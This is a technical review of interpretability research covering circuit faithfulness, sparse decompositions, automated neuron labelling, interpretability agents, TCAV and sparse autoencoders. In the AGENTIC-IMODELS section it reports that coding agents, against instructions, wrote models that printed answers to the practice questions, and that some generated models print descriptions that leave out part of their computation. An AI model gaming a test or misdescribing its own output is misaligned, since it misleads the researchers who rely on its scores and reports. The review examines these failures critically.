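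Someone reading one of these circuits would confidently make wrong predictions about the model, the opposite of what happened with the bracket circuit. Adding same-gender sentences to the search would rule out this mistake, but the search would still accept any other rule that happened to fit the examples.

### How a mask can invent a circuit

A mask can create behaviour that the full network doesn't have, because choosing what to switch off is a kind of training. In earlier studies that Drori cites, choosing a mask was enough to make networks with random weights perform well on image tasks.

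Suppose four nodes respond to male names and add 2, −2, 1 and −1 to the score for the word "is". In the full network these contributions cancel out, so a male name has no effect on that score. If the search switches off the two negative nodes, the remaining two add 3, and the "circuit" predicts "is" after every male name. The circuit's nodes and weights all come from the full network, but the full network never behaves this way. A large network contains a huge number of such combinations.

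Layer normalisation makes this easier. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, and Zhang had to block this amplification when comparing circuits in pruned vision transformers. For example, suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the rest of the network adds 30 in an unrelated direction. The combined length is √(10² + 30²) ≈ 31.6, so after rescaling to length 1, the right answer has a strength of 10 ÷ 31.6 ≈ 0.32.

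Suppose a mask keeps only five of the 100 nodes, which together add 0.5 to the right answer, and reduces everything else to 0.5 too. The length falls to about 0.71, so the right answer has a strength of 0.5 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.71. The circuit gives a stronger answer than the original network with a twentieth of the nodes. If the program had divided by the original length of 31.6 instead, the strength would have been about 0.016.

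Drori tested this by making the pruned models use the full models' scaling factors. The circuits became much larger at the same task loss, so the small ones had relied on the amplification. But the change did not reliably make the circuits faithful. On same-gender sentences, they did better than before in a model 3,072 channels wide but worse in one 1,024 channels wide. Drori found this surprising and suggests that luck in tuning the search for each model may have played a part.

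Gao and colleagues make another correction after the search, fitting two numbers that scale and shift the circuit's final scores. This can help a small circuit, but they say it is unclear whether it is justified in general.

### Is the search at fault, or the sparse training?

Drori blames the search and says the results are little evidence of whether sparse training is worthwhile. That seems right, because nothing in the experiments suggests the sparse models themselves are harder to understand than they look. But the 16-fold reduction depends on the same kind of search, so someone still needs to repeat that comparison with a search that finds faithful circuits.

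Gao and colleagues fixed switched-off nodes at their averages, while Drori set them to zero, having found that this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on Drori's post reported that the opposite was generally true in similar experiments. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although matching a pronoun to a name would then have taken about 100 nodes. The original circuits may therefore be better than the replication suggests, but using averages doesn't solve the basic problem, because a search can still switch off nodes whose absence happens to help.

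Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In this test, swapping two values of a node should not matter if the explanation treats them as equivalent. Replacing a node's activation with any value it takes in the training data should not matter either if the explanation treats the node as irrelevant. The researchers argue that using averages is still unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because disturbing a network usually makes it perform worse. The nonsense circuit weakens that argument, because a search that tries many disturbances can find the rare ones that improve performance.

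They also rely on checking that switching off the circuit ruins the task. This check would expose a circuit that the model never uses, but it might miss the pronoun circuit's missing attention step, because the full model probably uses the nodes that detect names. The bracket circuit has better support, because the researchers tested their explanation on the full model with new kinds of input.

A researcher who works on a related method, parameter decomposition, replied to the post with a suggestion for making the search stricter. After the first search chooses which nodes to keep, a second search looks for a combination of the others, switched on or off, that makes the circuit fail. In the example with four nodes, the first search keeps the nodes that add 2 and 1. The second search leaves the other two on, so the total returns to 0 and the circuit fails. A faithful circuit would survive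 because the nodes outside it make little difference in any combination. Without limits, the second search could break good circuits by exploiting random noise, so the researcher makes it choose one combination for a whole batch of examples.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this idea to a language model with 67 million weights. They split its weight tables into many simple pieces and train the pieces so that only a few matter for any one input. They then search for the most damaging way to switch off the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, and the output should stay the same. This is a much harder test than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. In their announcement, read out on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they say their work "casts some doubt on the faithfulness" of what most other methods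 find. However, they did not build their pieces from weight-sparse models, so we don't yet know how the string-closing circuit would do on this test.

The problem also occurs outside sparse models. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined three well-known circuits and found that their measured faithfulness depended heavily on the details of the ablation. With a more precise method, two of them were much less faithful than originally reported, including the GPT-2 circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a popular tool that replaces parts of a model with a simpler network. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the tool could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts while still matching the model's outputs. The usual reward for sparsity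 encouraged this.

### Sparse pieces of an existing model

If few connections make circuits easier to read, it would be much cheaper to find them in a dense model than to train a sparse one. In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a way to do this. They approximate each weight table W by the product of two tables, A and B, that are mostly zeros:

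W ≈ AB

The columns of A and the rows of B define new units between the original inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Suppose ten outputs depend on ten inputs only through the average of those inputs. The original table needs 100 weights to express this, but a single unit can do it with 20 connections, ten in and ten out. A person can also study one unit more easily than 100 separate weights.

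The method chooses A and B to minimise

average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K weights other than zero

where h is an input to the table, taken from real text. The original and the replacement therefore only have to agree on the kinds of input that the model normally receives, as with the traces for single photographs. To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and hold the rest at their averages.

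They first replaced one table in each of several models, the largest with 27 billion weights. The new units needed fewer connections to reproduce a task than those from transcoders, networks trained to imitate a component using a few active features. Fitting them also took less than 1 per cent as much text. In GPT-2, this was still true when the researchers set the switched-off units to zero instead of their averages. That check is relevant to the disagreement over Drori's circuits, but it doesn't test whether each unit plays the same role in the circuit as in the full model.

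The ranking may make circuits more faithful. It scores units one at a time rather than searching for combinations that happen to give the right answer, so it is less likely to rely on cancellation. Drori expected other circuits to be more faithful for much the same reason.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and neuron tables in the small version of GPT-2 and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch. After they retrained the remaining weights, the two models predicted text about equally well. The replacement had used 20.6 million tokens, about 0.7 per cent of the 2.9 billion that the sparse model needed. This excludes GPT-2's original training, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain an existing model. Circuits in the two models were similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, switching off the sparse model's circuits barely affected performance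 or even improved it, whereas switching off the replacement's circuits impaired it.

This does not show that sparse training is unnecessary, because the sparse model was trained with a much milder version of Gao and colleagues' method. About 320 of every 1,000 weights were nonzero in both models, compared with 1 in 1,000 in their sparsest models, and the sparse model had no limit on its activations.

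Ordinary neurons may also be a better starting point than researchers once thought. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from a dense model's neurons are as sparse as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. But each neuron has thousands of connections, so even a reader who knows which neurons matter would struggle to work out from the weights how they produce the model's output.

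There is less evidence that people can understand the new units. Yan and colleagues examined six of the highest-ranked units in GPT-2 for a task that involves comparing numbers. A language model labelled each unit based on the texts that activated it most, and four of the six units seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. The researchers did not test whether anyone could use these labels to predict what GPT-2 would do.

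They also warn that the units are not unique. A different sample of text, starting point or limit on connections could produce a different set, and each set could yield its own small circuit for the same task. Only one of the largest model's tables was replaced. An approximation that works well on average can also differ from the original on rare inputs, including those that matter for safety.

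## AI systems as the readers of other models

Yan and colleagues used a language model to describe what their units responded to. Other researchers do the same for hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than people could examine, and often use a program to test the descriptions as well. An interpretability score from such a test shows only whether a machine can use an explanation, not whether a person can, which is what the human tests in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme measure.

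### Describe, predict, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the basic method. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the steps for one neuron:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text that activate the neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common.
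2. Using only the description and a passage, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ the predicted one, and ā and s̄ their averages, the score is

Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predicted and actual activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose the passage is "The dog chased a cat" and the neuron's activations are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2. The description "words for dogs" leads the model to predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which scores 60 ÷ √(48 × 80) ≈ 0.97. The description "words for animals" leads it to predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, which scores 60 ÷ √(48 × 120) ≈ 0.79.

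The second description is too broad because it doesn't distinguish cats from dogs, but it still scores fairly well. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, criticises the method for this bias. It also tried a simpler test called detection, in which a language model reads whole passages and identifies those that contain the feature. Smaller, cheaper models can do this reliably, so researchers can check each description against many more passages.

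OpenAI reported that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's response to them. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than human-written ones. As with network dissection, even a perfect score doesn't show how the network uses the neuron's output.

### A program in place of participants

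Researchers already had a way to test the interpretability of image networks with people. Participants see photographs that strongly activate a unit and others that barely activate it, then decide which of two new photographs activates it more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* collected more than 130,000 such answers, but they covered only 767 units in nine models.

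In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each new photograph, the program calculates

Δ = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples

With Δ₊ for the photograph that really activates the unit more and Δ₋ for the other, the estimated chance of a right answer is

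p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋) ÷ 0.16),  where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the right photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.4 to the weak ones, and the wrong photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.2, Δ₋ is −0.1 and p is about 0.87. The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such pairs. (The paper multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. As the similarities lie between −1 and 1, that would cap the score at about 0.65, and many units score far higher.)

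The score's correlation with people's answers was 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for single units. Since only about 30 people had judged each unit, chance variation in their answers would have limited even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the score's predictions on units that nobody had judged. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave the task to 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low ones.

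This allowed the researchers to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suspect the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. Wider layers scored higher, as superposition would predict, although other differences between layers could also explain this.

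This score probably works so well because the similarity program's makers had tuned it to human judgements of which images look alike, and Zimmermann and colleagues used some of the earlier answers to set the value 0.16. But it may not work everywhere. When von Rad and Seuffert used the score for their pruned GoogLeNet networks, it was consistently low in the last layer, even though each unit there stands for one class, so the photographs that activate it should mostly show that class and be easy to match. Zimmermann and colleagues had left first and last layers out of their comparison, so someone would need to repeat the human test before relying on the score there.

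### When does a single weight matter?

Pictures and passages show what activates a unit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked on which text a single weight, a smaller component than a unit, makes a difference. They studied the weight-sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

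One program sets a single weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. It sends the places that account for 90 per cent of the change, with eight tokens on either side, to the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which writes a short Python function that returns true wherever the weight should matter. For example, one function returns true if the current token is "import" or "from". The program collects 100 candidate functions for each weight and keeps the best.

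To score a candidate, the program switches the weight off everywhere except where the function is true:

recovery = 1 − (error with the weight on only there − normal error) ÷ (error with the weight off everywhere − normal error)

A second check, called the inverse, measures the recovery with the weight on only where the function is false. Suppose the model's normal prediction error is 2.000, and it rises to 2.010 without the weight. If the error is 2.001 with the weight on only at "import" and "from", where the function is true, the recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. If the error is 2.009 with the weight on only at the other tokens, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, here 0.9, and a weight needs 0.75 to pass. The program rejects any function that is true for more than half of the tokens, because a function that is always true would get a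 perfect score without explaining anything.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the scoring on text that the language model had not seen. In the strictest test, a weight counts only if its average over ten new samples of text is reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text, one sample | New text, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
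| Sparse story model (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract of the same work, match the middle column. The full paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of the three columns. On the strictest test, most nonzero weights remain unexplained even in the sparse models, but the gap between sparse and dense models is large. This is partly because a single weight in a dense model seldom has much effect. Among weights with effects of similar size, the sparse models still did better.

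Labels for weights can be more precise than labels for neurons. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, so a label based on its activations would be "detects digits". The functions for its nine incoming weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits.

A weight can also fail because the permitted functions can't express the right rule. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best function that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, but the score rose to 0.83 once functions could look back up to eight tokens. None of the functions can express an idea like "this phrase refers to a person", so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard the shares they report as a lower bound.

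In this study, the language model only proposes the functions, which are then tested against the network's own errors, so fluent wording can't earn a high score. The shares still depend on the choice of language model. They differed by up to about 30 percentage points when three others were used in place of Gemini, although the order of the four networks stayed the same. The functions describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and some mean little to a person. For example, a function that is true for the fragments "th", "ode" and "b" may pass every check without making clear why those fragments go together.

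### Agents that run their own experiments

These methods use a fixed program to choose the evidence, but an agent can choose its own tests. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes early agents that do this, from 2023, and a set of functions with known answers for testing them. One function imitates a neuron that responds to ground transportation. The agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", get a response to "car", and then try planes and boats. The agents beat earlier automatic methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately, often because they missed details in noisy or irregular regions.

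*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that describes sparse-autoencoder features. To test a possible description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model, scores the description on seven measures, and uses the weakest scores to improve it. One feature was originally labeled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it mainly responded to informal French. If several unrelated descriptions fit a feature equally well, the agent reports it as polysemantic.

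After up to four revisions, a revised description ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each original description competed against four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80 per cent of the time. Claude and Gemini therefore did about as well as chance and GPT-4o mini did worse, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present the results as a consistent improvement.

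The ranking is also questionable, because four of the seven measures rely on a language model's judgement. For the French feature, one revised description ranked above the original even though the prompts written to match the revision activated the feature less than the control prompts did.

Their search for features is more convincing. Given groups of Python snippets, including some with double and some with single quotation marks, the program looked for neurons in a weight-sparse model that separate the groups. In under two minutes, it found two of the four neurons that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand for closing strings. The manual work took a researcher-day, but comparing the two times favors the program, because Gao and colleagues also had to work out how the neurons fit together, and they didn't start with snippets sorted by quotation mark.

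*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026) tested an agent against published research. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, was given the parts of six known circuits and had to work out what each part does. It had the usual tools, such as displaying an attention head's attention pattern or replacing the head's output with the one it produces on another prompt. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's answers matched those of the human researchers. The agent used 14 tool calls per part on average and designed some sensible experiments. For the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John", it replaced the people with a company and a client to test whether a head tracked grammar or the idea of giving.

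It often agreed with the published answers, but so did Claude when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison:

- The published answer may be wrong. Researchers had labelled one head a "previous-token head", but on ordinary text it gave the previous token the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.
- The agent may already know the answer. Asked from memory, Claude could list the heads in the "Mary" and "John" circuit and their roles. The judge, GPT-5, also showed signs of remembering it.
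- Without remembering a circuit, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

When Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones, the agent's accuracy fell sharply once more than 70 per cent of the mixture was noise, so it must have been using the evidence and not memory alone. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could interpret the results despite the noise or because it was relying on memory.

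They also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so swaps within a group of similar heads should change it less than swaps with heads outside the group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human researchers' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the automatic systems' groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test checks whether the agent grouped the heads correctly, but a correct group can still have a wrong description.

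### Models designed for machines to read

All of these systems read existing networks. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead use AI to design new models that other AI systems can read. They argue that AI agents now do much of the work of data analysis, but that the agents' tools print charts and tables meant for people.

The models predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its size and location. They are mostly equations, small trees and combinations of these, far simpler than deep networks. Each comes as Python code that fits the model to data, makes predictions, and prints a description of the fitted model. The language model GPT-4o reads only this description and answers questions about what the fitted model will do. The model's interpretability score is the share of questions GPT-4o answers correctly.

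Suppose the printed text is

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

One question might be what the prediction is when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. A harder question is what x₀ would have to be for a prediction of 8.95, and the answer is 3. GPT-4o failed a question of this second kind on a similar equation, although the text contained everything it needed. Other questions are which input matters most or where the output stops changing. These tests give a language model forward simulation and related tasks from studies with people.

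A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, writes the models. It edits the code, checks accuracy on 65 datasets and readability on 43 questions, records both scores and repeats the process. Nine runs produced 467 working models. Singh and colleagues held out another 157 questions for the final scores. They measured accuracy by ranking each model against all the others and 16 standard methods on every dataset, then scaling the average rank so that 0 is best and 1 is worst.

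| Model | Accuracy rank (lower is better) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a pretrained neural network | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (new) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (new) | 0.36 | 80% |
| Small decision tree with four end points (new) | 0.59 | 71% |
| Linear regression | 0.60 to 0.82 | 69% |

HingeEBM looks almost as accurate as the neural network and easier to read than linear regression, but its text describes only part of the model. HingeEBM first fits each input's effect with a line that can bend, then adds a second, more complex model to correct the remaining errors if they are large enough. The text omits the second model and replaces each bent line with a straight one. It also mislabels the result as "Ridge Regression", an ordinary linear method.

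In an example from the paper, the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below, but HingeEBM prints a single slope of 1.54. If x₂ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the printed equation gives −3.19, while the true value is −0.6. Singh and colleagues say the hidden part of the model captures the change in slope, so the model's actual prediction should be much closer to −0.6. A person or machine that relied on the printed equation would be badly wrong about what the model does.

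The score can miss this because Singh and colleagues measure accuracy and readability on different data. They measure accuracy on the 65 real datasets, where the hidden corrections can help a lot. The readability questions are about models fitted to small artificial datasets, many of them simple enough for the printed equation to be nearly right. Nobody measured how closely the printed texts match the models on the real data. Like HingeEBM, several of the ten models that the paper highlights make predictions with one method and print another. The tree with four end points seems to print the method it uses, but it is also much less accurate.

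Some of the coding agents cheated more openly. Although told not to, they wrote models that printed the answers to the 43 practice questions. Those models scored much lower on the 157 new questions, which revealed the cheating.

### Do the new models help other agents?

Singh and colleagues gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents and tested the agents on BLADE, a set of 13 research questions with datasets and analyses by human experts. GPT-4o compared each agent's analysis with the experts' and scored it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

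| Agent | Standard tools | With the new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The researchers also recommended two existing packages of interpretable models in the same words. Copilot's scores changed by less than 4 per cent and Codex's rose by about 3 per cent, so a strong recommendation alone doesn't explain the gains. On a mortgage dataset, the printed coefficients helped agents notice that gender had a small effect, which they tended to miss with standard tools.

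This is good evidence that the texts are useful to agents. It is weaker evidence that the analyses became more accurate, because GPT-4o was the reader used in designing the models and also marked the results. It may simply give higher marks to analyses that quote clear coefficients, even when those coefficients leave out part of the model. The agent that was already best also gained the least.

No people took part in any of these tests. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures whether a person would understand the models, and leave that to future studies.

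### Can a machine stand in for a person?

The main argument for machine readers is scale. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent costs about $6 per 1,000 features with a cheap language model, and nobody could hire enough people to read every feature in a large network. If an agent is going to do the analysis, it also makes sense to test whether the agent can read the model, and Singh and colleagues use the right participant for that test.

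But their score can't replace a test with people. Scores from two other language models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o alone. People may still disagree with the models, as Wang and colleagues' human raters often did.

A language model could find an explanation harder or easier to use than a person would. When 12 inputs all mattered, GPT-4o could predict the output of only 24 per cent of the models, although a person with a calculator might manage that easily. But a language model can take in a long table of corrections that most people would give up on. An explanation's score also depends on which language model reads it, so the score could change when a new one comes out, even if the explanation and the people who need it stay the same. GPT-5.4 answered only half of the practice questions about HingeEBM correctly, partly because it declined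 to answer when the text lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed.

A language model that reads a network well might still help people indirectly by answering their questions about it. They would then depend on its answers being correct. The model can also give a correct answer without having learned it from the network, as Claude can when it remembers a published circuit.

Testing a small sample with people would address much of this. Zimmermann and colleagues checked a score with only 236 participants and 168 units, then applied it to 70 million units. The same approach would suit Singh and colleagues' printed texts, since people could answer the same 157 questions. The test should also include real datasets and inputs where the hidden part of a model changes its prediction. Correct answers to those questions from the text alone would show that the text describes the whole model,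 though a reader could understand the text perfectly and still get them wrong.

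## Translating a network's internals into concepts and words

The equations from Singh and colleagues' models are readable partly because their inputs can have familiar names, such as a house's size, whereas the activations inside a deep network have no names. Researchers who want to explain such a network without pruning or retraining it have to supply the words themselves. They can choose a human concept and look for it in the activations, or find a pattern in the activations and look for words that describe it.

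### Starting from a human concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat explanation as translation between two spaces. A network's state is a list of numbers, while people think in concepts such as stripes, a difference that Kim later stressed in her answer to LeCun. The researchers' method translates a concept into a direction among the activations, called a concept activation vector. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, an analyst takes four steps:

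1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector v has length 1 and points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped side.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along v.

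For a photograph x, the result of the last step is the sensitivity

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations, h is the zebra score that the later layers calculate from them, and ∇h lists the effect on h of a tiny change in each neuron. The score for the whole class is

TCAV score = zebra photographs with S(x) > 0 ÷ all zebra photographs

The photograph network, whose output is h₁ + h₂, shows why the fourth step is necessary. A classifier can easily separate left-lit photographs from right-lit ones using v = (0.71, −0.71). But both neurons raise the output equally, so ∇h is (1, 1) and the sensitivity is 0.71 − 0.71 = 0. The layer encodes which side is lit, but the output does not depend on it. By contrast, for unevenly lit photographs, v is (0.71, 0.71) and the sensitivity is about 1.4.

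In a deeper network, ∇h varies between photographs. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra photographs have gradients of (2, −1), (1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (−1, 0.5). The sensitivities are 0.4, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so a concept could reach 1 while having almost no effect on the network's output for any photograph.

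Even a random set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

In two widely used image classifiers, the method confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to label gender. An analyst can use the method to check for a suspected bias without studying individual neurons.

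To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on each. The TCAV scores closely matched this measure. The researchers then showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people, who correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Nobody in the study saw the TCAV scores, so the result is evidence against saliency maps but doesn't show that people would do better with concepts.

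In a medical example closer to real use, the method was applied to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. It showed that a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 also had a high score for grade 1, which the model often mistook for grade 2. The results were in terms the reviewing doctor already used, and she said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance for grade 1.

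The main limitation is that somebody has to think of a concept before testing it. If a network recognises zebras partly by something nobody tests, a high score for stripes won't reveal it. The vector also represents whatever the chosen examples have in common, which may not be what the analyst meant. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, so the vector may have captured business suits.

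### Starting from the network

A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite direction. It extracts features from the activations, and people or language models name them afterwards. It relies on superposition, and on only a few features being active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard design. For a list of activations x, it calculates

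z = ReLU(Wx + c),  x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where z says how active each of m features is, d₁ to dₘ are the features' directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part measures the error, and the second penalizes activity with weight λ. There are usually many more features than activations, for example 16, 32 or 64 times as many.

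The pentagon from Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which stores five features in two numbers, shows why the sparsity penalty is needed. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions can exactly reproduce a point at distance 1 along one feature's direction by setting that feature to 1. It can also do so by setting each of the two neighbouring features to 1.62, because their sideways parts cancel. The penalty is λ for the first description and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that the description with the lowest penalty is also the one the network uses.

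Early work in 2023 found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers. Researchers later trained autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. This method doesn't require guessing in advance which concepts a network uses, but someone has to name the features it finds, and there can be many. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders for a single layer of a 2-billion-weight Gemma model had 73,728 features each.

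### How far to trust the features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and level of activity.

When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, which strictly limits how many features can be active for each input, recovered 43 per cent. The features they found were almost all among the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still give a reader the wrong list of parts, with the rare concepts missing.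 (The test assumes that real features resemble independent random directions, which may make it harder or easier than the real task.)

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping one component at or near its random starting values. These versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
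| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to what the model recalls | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one version of the partly random features, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point during training, which leaves considerable room to learn. But if features kept that close to random directions are nearly as easy to describe as fully trained ones, a convincing description is poor evidence that training discovered one of the network's own concepts.

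*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30 per cent of features recur when researchers train the same autoencoder again from a different random start. It also cites studies in which a plain linear classifier detected concepts better than autoencoder features did, even with little data or wrong labels. Autoencoder features were also less effective for changing a model's behaviour than prompting, or than a direction calculated as the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples.

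Two of these simpler methods, the classifier and the difference of averages, are closely related to concept activation vectors. Someone who already knows which concept they are looking for should therefore probably start with examples of it. Autoencoders remain useful for suggesting concepts nobody had thought of, as long as a separate experiment checks each suggestion.

### Naming the neurons themselves

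Building circuits from neurons requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error. But Arora and colleagues had to change two things in their method before their neuron circuits were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of a block of neurons, each of which mixes many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Autoencoder features still looked somewhat sparser under the older way of estimating each neuron's effect, but a newer estimate closed that gap.

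They then traced how a Llama model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A program found 257 neurons with a strong effect on the answer. The researchers picked 23 of these whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50 questions of this kind.

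These experiments are better evidence than the names, because they show that the neurons do roughly what the names suggest. But fewer than a tenth of the 257 neurons were named, and adjusting one of the six groups, "state", did not change the top answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### A model that teaches its user

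All these methods give every reader the same labels. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should explain itself in conversation and adapt to the user. They call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative in explaining, does so over many turns, and develops an understanding of what the user knows and misunderstands. The user also develops an understanding of the model.

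The model's representation of the user can be as simple as a record that they don't know what gravitational waves are, or as elaborate as an organised map of their knowledge. Without one, the model would explain what the user needs only by luck or by explaining everything at length.

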